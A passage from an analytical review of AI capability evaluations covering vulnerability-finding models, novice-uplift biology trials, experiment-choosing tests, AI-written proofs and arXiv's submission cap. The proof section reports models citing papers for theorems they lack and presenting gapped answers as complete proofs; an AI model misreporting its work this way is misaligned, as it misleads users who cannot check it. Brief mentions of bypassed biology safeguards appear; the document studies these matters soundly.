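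Niels Provos combined a good harness with unusual expertise. He had added the code containing the 27-year-old flaw to OpenBSD in 1998. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), he describes running a home-made harness on that code. Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper public model, identified the flaw, and Opus 4.6 confirmed it with "some manual steering". Knowing the code gave Provos a large head start, but he then improved the harness and used it to find new flaws in widely used software, one of them 18 years old and found with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model. Each investigation cost between $30 and $150. *Code-Augur* reports that, for $1.39, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro found a wolfSSL flaw first reported by Mythos.

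### Working attacks

The critics also object that finding a flaw is only half of what Mythos did. AISLE asked its models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw. Several gave plausible answers, but none suggested Mythos's solution, and nobody tested their ideas. In a later comparison, AISLE said it was not claiming to match Mythos at building attacks. Fort argues that defenders seldom need to build them. That is mostly true, but a working attack proves that a flaw is real, so a model that can build one will waste less of its users' time.

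The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Mythos could carry out attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, tested in May, took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that the earlier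 version had failed.

These tests support Anthropic's claims about attacks but don't measure how well a model searches source code for unknown flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test attacks, and puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It says the size of the advance in finding flaws is unclear. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running them.

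### Searching the same codebase

The fairest comparison would give two systems the same whole codebase and the same budget, and have the software's maintainers judge the results. The closest test so far involved curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Epoch AI reports that Mythos found one minor flaw in curl in the spring and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched curl's code heavily, so there may have been little left to find.

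On 24 August, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Mythos could find no further flaws in curl and that OpenAI's security tool also listed none. AISLE then ran its own system and sent curl 29 reports. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that curl's security team confirmed six of them within days as flaws that deserved a public record, all of low severity.

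The design is much better than in the April tests, because nobody knew the answers beforehand and AISLE didn't check its own results. But it still favours whoever searches second, because the flaws Mythos found had already been removed from the code AISLE searched. The result shows that Mythos missed some flaws, but not how many AISLE would have missed if it had gone first. We also don't know what either side spent. Fort's post doesn't name the models inside AISLE's system, so the six flaws are evidence that a specialist firm's harness can find flaws, but not necessarily that cheap models can.

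## Do language models let novices do expert biology?

Governments and AI companies worry that models could help untrained people make biological weapons, so researchers have paid novices to attempt biological tasks with and without a model. By contrast, specialists ran nearly all the tests on software flaws, and nobody compared amateur mathematicians who had ChatGPT with similar amateurs who didn't.

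Two such studies came out in February 2026. In one, novices with models did several times better on written problems than novices with only the web, and sometimes better than experts. In the other, which took place in a real laboratory, novices with models were no more likely to finish the main set of tasks than novices with only the web.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran the written study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

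| | On paper | At the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57: ten mostly from the humanities and social sciences, 47 with technical backgrounds who could program | 153, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory work |
| Time | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Comparison | Web search without AI features | The web, with AI tools blocked |
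| Models | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | The same three companies' models of summer 2025 |
| Safeguards | Models sometimes refused | Safety classifiers switched off |
| Expert scores | On four of the eight tests | None |
| Success with models | Just over 17% of answers | 5.2% finished the core tasks |
| Success with the web only | About 5% of answers | 6.6% finished the core tasks |

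### On paper

Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) but describe it as novices with models being 4.16 times as accurate as the others. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with models, which is still a very large improvement.

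On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices scored 5% with the web and 28% with language models, while expert virologists scored 22%. On a test about handling human pathogens, novices scored 10% with the web and 41% with models, while experts scored 31%. Experts outscored novices with models on only one of the four tests the experts took, a molecular biology test, by 33% to 25%. The scores look low partly because several tests asked people to pick every correct statement from a list.

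The experts, though, had no AI assistance and much less time. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on the comparable tests. So the result shows that a novice with a model and plenty of time can beat a hurried expert without one, but not that the model makes up for the whole difference in training.

Models didn't help on the longest task, a virology design problem that took up to 13 hours. The web group scored 58% and the model group 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the published paper the task was based on, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, much of the models' value on the other tests came from finding and explaining published work. I wouldn't rely heavily on this, because only about 15 people attempted the task and their instructions accidentally left out a required part.

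Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants using models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. They take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly work. But the figure comes from participants' written comments, so it also includes anyone who was never refused or didn't mention a refusal.

### Models that did better without the novice

On most of the tests, the best model alone scored higher than the novices who were using models. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49% and the novices scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, a model alone scored 60% and the novices scored 42%. The models answered after a single prompt, without an elaborate harness.

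A novice who simply copied a good model's answers would have done better than the average participant. Instead, about 83% of participants tried to verify what the models told them, and about half said they were unsure when comparing different models' answers. A person who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one may throw away the right one when checking. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

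Comparing the novices with the best model is a little unfair to them, because they couldn't know in advance which model that would be. On the pathogen test, the novices scored 41%, matching the average model. They beat even the best model, 28% to 21%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. But some participants found questions from that test posted online, and only one person answered each of its 18 questions.

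The lesson also applies only to tests with an answer key. Copying the model's answer is the best strategy when the model is usually right and a mistake loses one mark. In the First Proof tests, the novice struggled because nobody had marked which answers were bad. Even with models, the participants were badly overconfident, scoring about 45% when they reported 100% confidence.

### At the bench

By early 2025 o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, but nobody knew whether it could help a beginner do lab work. Hong and colleagues gave participants five tasks representing the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Accurate pipetting was a warm-up, and measuring RNA was an extension.

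Participants got goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods, identify the equipment and order materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. Before randomisation, everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The people judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Half of the participants were studying a biological science, so many were less experienced in laboratory work than in biology.

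Active Site's summary gives the share of each group that succeeded:

| Task | With models (77 people) | Web only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% (4 people) | 7% (5 people) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and its difference is significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts.

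Partial progress looks better for the models. Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of DNA assembly. The steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also completed the first three. If models mainly helped people get started, that advantage would show up again at many later steps. Using a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, Hong and colleagues estimate a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that language models helped people get further.

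Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks, allowing for differences in people's general laboratory skill. They estimated that a novice with language models is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice without them. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability under the statistical model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. So language models may have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to trust it less than the main analysis they had registered in advance.

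### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

Four people finished in one group and five in the other, but the trial was too small to show that models don't help. Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects a real effect, and it depends on how many people succeed as well as how many take part. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the web group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, they would then have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference, but only about 6% of participants finished.

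Five people in the web group finished, so at least 13 in the model group, more than twice as many, would have had to finish for the difference to pass the trial's threshold for statistical significance.

If models doubled a novice's odds of finishing, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%, or nine or ten people out of 77. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. If models tripled the odds, about 17% would finish, and the trial would still have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

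The trial does provide evidence against an effect as large as the one its designers planned for. Detecting a smaller effect would take a much bigger trial. If the true improvement is 1.42 times, from 6.6% to about 9.4%, a trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting it. A trial that used easier tasks, or a measure of partial progress chosen in advance, would need far fewer people.

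An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had the same problem more severely. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a human protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed the three-day task. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without, and tests confirmed the protein for three and two of them, respectively.

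People using ChatGPT did three times as well on the first attempt, but a gap at least that large in their favour would turn up about a quarter of the time even if ChatGPT made no difference. The experimenters also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should drop formal significance tests and record in detail how people use the models. A government can't work out how much the risk has grown by watching ten people, but the approach is sensible for learning where people go wrong. For example, volunteers who tried an earlier version of ChatGPT with video kept hearing about a red button that their equipment didn't have.

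### Why the two results differ

Headlines that compare 4.16 with 1.42 exaggerate the gap, because 4.16 is a ratio of odds and 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. A fairer comparison is about 3.5 with 1.42, and the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. The improvement on paper was probably bigger, but how much bigger is uncertain.

Neither the age of the models nor their safeguards can explain the difference. Both studies used models from the first half and summer of 2025. The bench trial had its safety classifiers switched off, so safeguards should, if anything, have held back the novices in the written study.

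The obvious explanation is manual skill, since tacit knowledge is easier to pick up by watching someone than by reading a model's instructions. In the exit survey, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The model group could choose among several models, so their votes may have been split, but they still watched many videos despite having the best AI systems of the day. The model group's confidence in the models also fell between the second week and the eighth, while the web group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

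Yet manual skill doesn't explain the differences between tasks very well. The models seemed to help most with cell culture, which is among the most hands-on of the five tasks. They did worst on DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty is choosing the right materials and method at a computer. Hong and colleagues report that the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with models placed their first orders sooner than the web group, but they were no quicker to order the right things.

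In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for DNA assembly, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of these as asking for the right ones. But many of the 56 ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of the 60 succeeded.

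How hard the manual work appears depends on how many people had a good plan. If 56 people had one and 12 succeeded, the success rate at the bench was 21%. If only 29 had one, it was 41%. Bad planning and poor technique both mattered, since 17 people with a workable plan still failed. Bad advice can't fully explain the results, though, because 14 people in the web group succeeded without any AI advice.

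Poor elicitation probably played some part as well. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph, even though that is an obvious way to ask whether one's cells look healthy. But people who used the models more, or who uploaded more pictures, weren't noticeably better at cell culture. This is only weak evidence against the elicitation explanation, because people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help. A better test would randomly give some participants much more training in using models.

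### Have newer models changed the picture?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes they found in earlier models and give better answers to badly written prompts. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which is plausible because better advice removes one known cause of failure. But they studied the models' advice, not what people did with it, and nobody seems to have published a trial of novices using 2026 models in the lab.

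Results of this kind have gone out of date before. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the earlier studies of written planning. OpenAI found at most a mild and statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4 among 100 participants, and the RAND Corporation found no significant difference in quality between plans made with and without a model. A couple of years later, Zhang and colleagues found a large effect on written tasks. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing estimates across studies with such different tasks, so this is only a hint of what might happen in the laboratory. They concluded in September 2026 that uplift still mainly affects digital work, but the main laboratory trial behind that conclusion, by Hong and colleagues, used models from 2025.

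Most of the developers' recent tests don't involve human participants. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November, introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes another test in which GPT-6.2 Astra carries out as much as it can of a simulated laboratory workflow on its own. These tests can show that a model has become a better adviser, but, like GPQA, they don't measure how well a beginner would do using it.

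Automation might make a beginner's lack of manual skill matter less. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments with DNA. Someone could order an experiment there without knowing how to do it. But the laboratory still relies on the expertise of other people, who built it, prepared its supplies, restocked it and fixed some of its breakdowns. Turner also notes that the demonstrations didn't involve living cells and didn't test novices.

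### Does help for experts matter more?

Some critics of these trials think they test the wrong people. An expert needs less help, so a model that can't get a beginner through a whole project may still get an expert through. On this view, dangerous uplift would reach experts first, and trials with novices would detect it late.

A hypothetical project with five steps, all of which must succeed, shows why this could be true. If a novice has a 30% chance at each step and an expert 80%, and a model adds ten percentage points to both, the novice's chance of finishing rises from 0.2% to 1.0% and the expert's from 33% to 59%. The novice's chance more than quadruples, but it rises by less than one percentage point, while the expert's rises by 26. Helping the expert is therefore far more likely to result in an additional finished project. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about well-resourced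 groups, which may get less relative uplift but can do more with a small improvement.

Some evidence suggests that experts do benefit, at least on written tasks. In OpenAI's study of GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among experts with doctorates and by only 0.25 among students, though neither gain was statistically significant. In a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, but even the best of those plans wasn't fully workable.

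Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), however, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a lack of experience is a weak safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They base this on their own and their colleagues' laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports them. More than half of the web group learned to grow human cells with no teacher and no AI, which the researchers hadn't expected. But only about one participant in 17 finished all three core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks of paid time.

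The number of people attempting a project also matters, because there are far more novices than experts. In the invented example, the model adds as many finished projects among 34 novices as it does for one expert. If more than 34 novices attempted the project for every expert, most of the extra successes would come from novices. If the project had ten steps instead of five, it would take thousands of novices to match one expert. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many difficult steps a project has and who would actually try it, and neither trial was designed to measure these.

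## What does an expert user still add?

The biology trials tested how much a model helps a beginner. An expert may also help a model by choosing the problem, steering the work and judging the answer. Models now need little steering when a problem is well defined, and in one recent test the best of them chose experiments more efficiently than experts did. Experts are hardest to replace as judges, except where a computer can check the result.

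### Choosing

Liam Price didn't have to work out which problem deserved attention, because Erdős had posed it and Bloom had put it on a public list. Amateurs who pick from such lists rely on an expert's judgement. Abouzaid and colleagues, who organise First Proof, think finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions is at least as important as proving things. They also say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do this. Existing tests cover narrower choices.

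In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments for a given problem. They wrote eight tasks in AI research, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning language models, and kept the details secret to prevent solutions from leaking. The person or model being tested described an experiment in words, and a separate model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. This cycle then repeated. Using the same model for all the coding kept programming skill out of the measurement. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip made for AI work, and had to finish within 120 hours.

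The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, but didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline. If the best expert needed 23 hours of computing to reach a certain score, the model would typically need about 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small, but any lead is impressive because the comparison is between the model's average and the best human attempt. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

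Since the experts worked without AI, the experiment doesn't measure what an expert would add to Opus 5.5. The transcripts suggest that an expert might help tell real improvements from lucky ones. Training is partly random, so a run can score better than the last one by chance. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result would hold. Someone who combined the experts' habit of measuring variation with the model's choices might beat both the experts and the model.

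The tasks also made choosing easier than it usually is, because every submission got a score and the aim was to raise it. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and the scoring method. The efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54 times. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts never faced the harder version, so their efficiency might have fallen too.

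The models also invented little. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 final submissions by novelty, and none contained a component missing from the existing literature, nor did any of the experts' submissions. Most submissions from the experts, and most from the more efficient model runs, combined known methods in new ways.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) addresses the question of what to work on more directly. It compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the ideas that human researchers in the same areas later pursued. The agents fell well short of the human level, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. They were better at naming the directions a field was taking than at developing those directions into the specific approaches researchers then tried.

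But *IdeaTaste* treats the research community's choices as the standard of good taste, and the community can be wrong. On Erdős problem 1196, the specialists had all started with the same unhelpful move. An agent that proposed the successful approach in 2025 would have lost marks because no specialist had chosen it. *IdeaTaste* is therefore better evidence that models choose differently from researchers than that they choose worse.

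In Anthropic's TASTE test, the task is to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, with experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. Other researchers agree with the key about 77% of the time, and Fable 5 agreed with it 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the test has only 92 pairs of proposals, so Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from chance. Human experts still seem better at choosing problems, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that models can choose experiments.

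### Steering

First Proof's rules prohibited any steering, and one system still proved nine of the ten problems in October. But a mathematical problem is unusually easy to hand over to an AI system because its statement specifies what counts as an answer. In other fields somebody has to make decisions along the way, so experiments in those fields better show how much the user's knowledge adds.

In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper, look for errors in its code and suggest further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead. Members of the AI-led teams weren't supposed to read the paper, the data or the code themselves.

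The teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, the AI-assisted teams 91% and the AI-led teams 37%. The organisers had already reproduced every result with minimal changes, such as correcting file paths, so the results that the AI-led teams failed to reproduce were reproducible.

All the participants were researchers, so Brodeur and colleagues compared experts who could use their knowledge with experts who had to set most of it aside, not with novices. A real novice would know less but could at least read the paper. Some of the AI-led teams' trouble may also have been technical. The original code was in Stata or R, two statistics programs, but these teams had to start with ChatGPT's built-in Python and could run code on their own computers only if that failed.

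The results appeared in June 2026, but they come from sessions held between February and November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to the working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025). Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound on what AI can do.

*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) compares an AI system's attempt to reproduce a 1996 paper with that of a human team, which wrote its own analysis in about 45 hours. The team was slightly more accurate on some demographic variables, but the system did better at recovering the paper's main finding and reproducing its graph. Although the comparison covers only one paper, the task was harder than rerunning existing code.

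The human team also found that the paper left some decisions open, such as how to construct its scale of racism. Anyone reproducing it can try different versions until the results match the published numbers, even if the original researchers used another version. A sociologist might know which version was usual in 1996, while a novice, or a model told to match the numbers, has less reason to stop at the right one.

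Two other experiments directly compared users, and their results seem to disagree. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) studied employees of a large British company. According to Fortune (2026), web analysts (who regularly write for the company's website), marketing specialists, and data scientists and software developers all outlined an article and then wrote it, some with the company's AI tools and some without. AI helped people with some relevant skill do unfamiliar work, but it stopped closing the gap when their own jobs were too far removed from the task, which is the "wall" of the title.

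The people who could not match the experts even with AI were technical staff, who presumably had no trouble using software. That suggests they lacked knowledge of the subject rather than skill with AI. The groups were small, however. SUFE's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* reports 12 web analysts and 26 marketing specialists, and only some people in the experiment had AI.

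*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026) reports nearly the opposite. Participants comparable to people early in their careers studied a technical subject on their own, either with a language model or with traditional resources. The model improved performance on average, but some people gained far more than others. Their ability to get good output from the model, filter it and verify it predicted the gains, while their grades and prior knowledge did not.

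The two results can be reconciled. Anand's participants were all learners, so they probably differed much less in knowledge than a web analyst and a software developer do when both have to write a web article. An experiment without experts can't measure what an expert would add. Knowing the subject also makes it easier to verify a model's output, so verification isn't purely a skill with AI. Skill with AI may therefore explain most of the difference between one beginner and another, while knowledge of the subject matters more between beginners and specialists. Testing this would require one experiment that includes users from beginners to specialists and separately measures how well each handles a model.

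In *Vibe physics*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes in detail how he guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in high-energy physics using only text prompts. The paper was ready in two weeks instead of the usual year, and took more than 110 drafts and 36 million tokens.

Schwartz had also picked a problem that suited the model, at the level of a second-year graduate student, with a clear goal and an established theory behind it. A novice could also have asked for a hundred drafts, but would have had trouble saying what was wrong with the later ones. It is unclear how much of Schwartz's steering a newer model would need. On the four TasteVal tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the score, Opus 4.5 had 0.14 times the efficiency of the best experts with the score visible, while Opus 5.0 had 1.12 times. Those tasks aren't physics, but an eightfold difference suggests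 that accounts of supervising a model go out of date quickly.

### Judging

Using a model can even make experts worse at finding errors. In the social science experiment, AI-assisted teams found significantly fewer major coding errors than teams without AI in the same seven hours. Brodeur and colleagues found no measurable offsetting benefit from the assistance. Newer models are probably better at finding such errors, but a team that relies on them still has to notice the errors they miss.

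First Proof's referees provide the most detailed record of what goes wrong in AI-written proofs. In the June round, they noticed that the answers tended to cover routine steps meticulously and the hardest ones hastily. Some attributed a crucial claim to "standard arguments" that weren't enough to prove it, and others cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Abouzaid and colleagues list missing or incorrect references in more than half of the 39 answers, including many of the correct ones.

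Plain GPT-5.5 Pro, the system closest to what a member of the public would use, made several of these mistakes. For problem 4, it cited an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had contributed the problem, for a theorem that the paper does not contain. The theorem was essentially the statement the model had to prove, and the rest of the proof followed trivially.

The error in its answer to problem 5 was subtler. The problem asks for a proof that a certain random process has only one invariant measure, a long-run pattern of behaviour that stays the same over time. The model relied on a published result that holds "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions that are negligible in a precise sense. The proof needed the result to hold everywhere, and closing that gap was the problem's main difficulty. The model presented its answer as a complete proof, and the referees thought the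 error would be hard for a non-expert to isolate.

OpenAI's prompt may have encouraged this. It required either a proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement, and instructed the model not to return until it had a complete proof. A model that can't prove the key step can appear to comply by citing something. A prompt that invited the model to mark its weakest step might give a novice more information to work with, though First Proof didn't test one.

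Non-experts have trouble spotting such errors partly because good mathematicians also leave out steps. A paper that proved every standard fact would be unreadable, so "by standard arguments" isn't suspicious in itself, and the reader has to know which facts really are standard. Long, correct passages around a gap make it harder to find, because a careful novice who checks a few steps will probably pick correct ones.

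A novice can't rely on style either, because the clearer of two answers may be the wrong one. GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to problem 8 was generally clear, but it lacked the most important step, and the referees rejected it. One referee called the model's answer to problem 6 "not well written", yet all three found the mathematics correct and complete.

Even an expert can take far longer to judge an answer than an AI takes to generate it. The answer to problem 10 from the harness ProofCouncil used the right approach but carried it out badly. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair the answer, which only a limited number of people could understand.

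### How much of this can Lean do?

Readers don't have to trust the steps of a proof that Lean has checked. If a step is justified only by "standard arguments", Lean won't accept the proof until someone supplies those arguments. Lean also rejects a proof that relies on a theorem found only in a false citation, unless someone adds the theorem as an assumption, and Lean can list a proof's assumptions automatically. The table applies this to mistakes from the June round of First Proof, whose answers were in ordinary mathematical prose.

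| Mistake | What a reader needs to notice it | Would Lean catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two inequalities that can't hold at every scale | Algebra, and the idea of testing them | Yes |
| A theorem that isn't in the cited paper | The paper, and enough background to read it | Yes |
| "Almost everywhere" used as "everywhere" | Knowing that the proof depends on the difference | Yes |
| The hardest step described as standard | Knowing that it isn't | Yes |
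| A made-up definition of a central term | Knowing the real definition | No |
| Another mathematician's argument without credit | Knowing that mathematician's work | No |

The made-up definition comes from Momus, Princeton's harness, in its answer to problem 10. The problem is to prove that certain algebras have a property called proper proximality. Momus defined the property incorrectly and cited a paper from before anyone had defined it for algebras of this kind. If someone had written that definition in Lean and proved the theorem from it, Lean would have accepted the proof, even though the theorem would be about a different property.

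Ordinary notation can cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. In Lean, subtraction between natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement that 5 is the only natural number *n* for which *n* − 5 = 0 is therefore true in ordinary arithmetic but false in Lean, where 3 also satisfies the equation. Someone who copies a conjecture into Lean without knowing this may change its meaning, and a model may then prove or disprove the altered version. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any statement can be proved from them.

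Someone who knows both Lean and the field still has to check the formal statement and the definitions it uses. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, which nobody had to do in Dan Abramov's case. It also has to be done only once per problem, so if experts agree on a formal statement beforehand, any number of amateurs can use it. This saves less work in fields where the basic definitions aren't yet in Lean, because experts have to check those too.

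Anyone can confirm some answers by calculation, without Lean, as with the Jacobian counterexample. But when all four systems solved First Proof's problem 7 with a counterexample, a shape built to break the proposed rule, confirming it took knowledge of topology. In GPT-5.5 Pro's version, the only indication of which of several standard methods it used was one passing word at the end, and a referee said this made the version difficult to verify. Whether a novice can check an answer depends mainly on whether the check is a calculation they can do themselves or hand to a computer.

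### When nobody checks

People who can't judge an answer, or don't try to, leave the checking to somebody else. Much of it falls to arXiv, the free online archive where researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science post papers before peer review. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month, with no more than three active at a time.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's reasons for the cap. There used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and volunteer moderators restrained the few who went well beyond it. AI has put that limit in doubt. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, roughly one for every four or five papers. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its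 tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

We can't tell from those figures how many of the papers were bad. AI also helps careful researchers work faster, and arXiv allows its use if authors disclose it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Other people's papers can then wait for days or weeks. arXiv described the unwanted papers as thin and narrow in scope, split from a single study, or dense and written by AI.

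arXiv also has a penalty for unchecked output. Authors risk a year's suspension if their paper contains what its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, calls "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to CERN Courier (2026). Examples include references to papers that don't exist and comments that the model left in the text, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers. A non-expert could find and remove all of these in an afternoon. The errors that First Proof's specialists spent two days finding would mostly remain, because a skipped step isn't incontrovertible evidence of anything.

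Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time volunteers have, not on how much science people are doing. That is a fair description, and it follows from the fact that writing a paper has become easy but judging one hasn't. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit, which gives authors a reason to check their work before sending it. But the limit is the same for everyone, so a researcher with three carefully checked papers in October had to hold one back, while somebody with two unchecked papers could submit both.

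## How does a demonstration become an overstated claim?

People can describe a result wrongly even after careful checking has shown it to be correct. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's head of science, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. The model had found existing solutions in published papers.

A demonstration usually becomes an overstated claim in stages. A developer makes many attempts and shows only the successes. A summary leaves out some of the human help, and the announcement makes the result sound newer or more complete than it was. Executives and journalists repeat the claim in fewer words. Somebody then corrects it, but the correction may reach fewer people. Those who notice the exaggeration often wrongly conclude that the system can't do the task at all.

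### From 4,000 problems to 372 results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. One proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. A human who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal", according to a mathematician quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). The question here is what outsiders can infer about the system from these proofs, which are not in doubt.

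OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model got a result worth releasing on 372 of them, or 9.3%. OpenAI counts 63% of those 372 as full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those posed.

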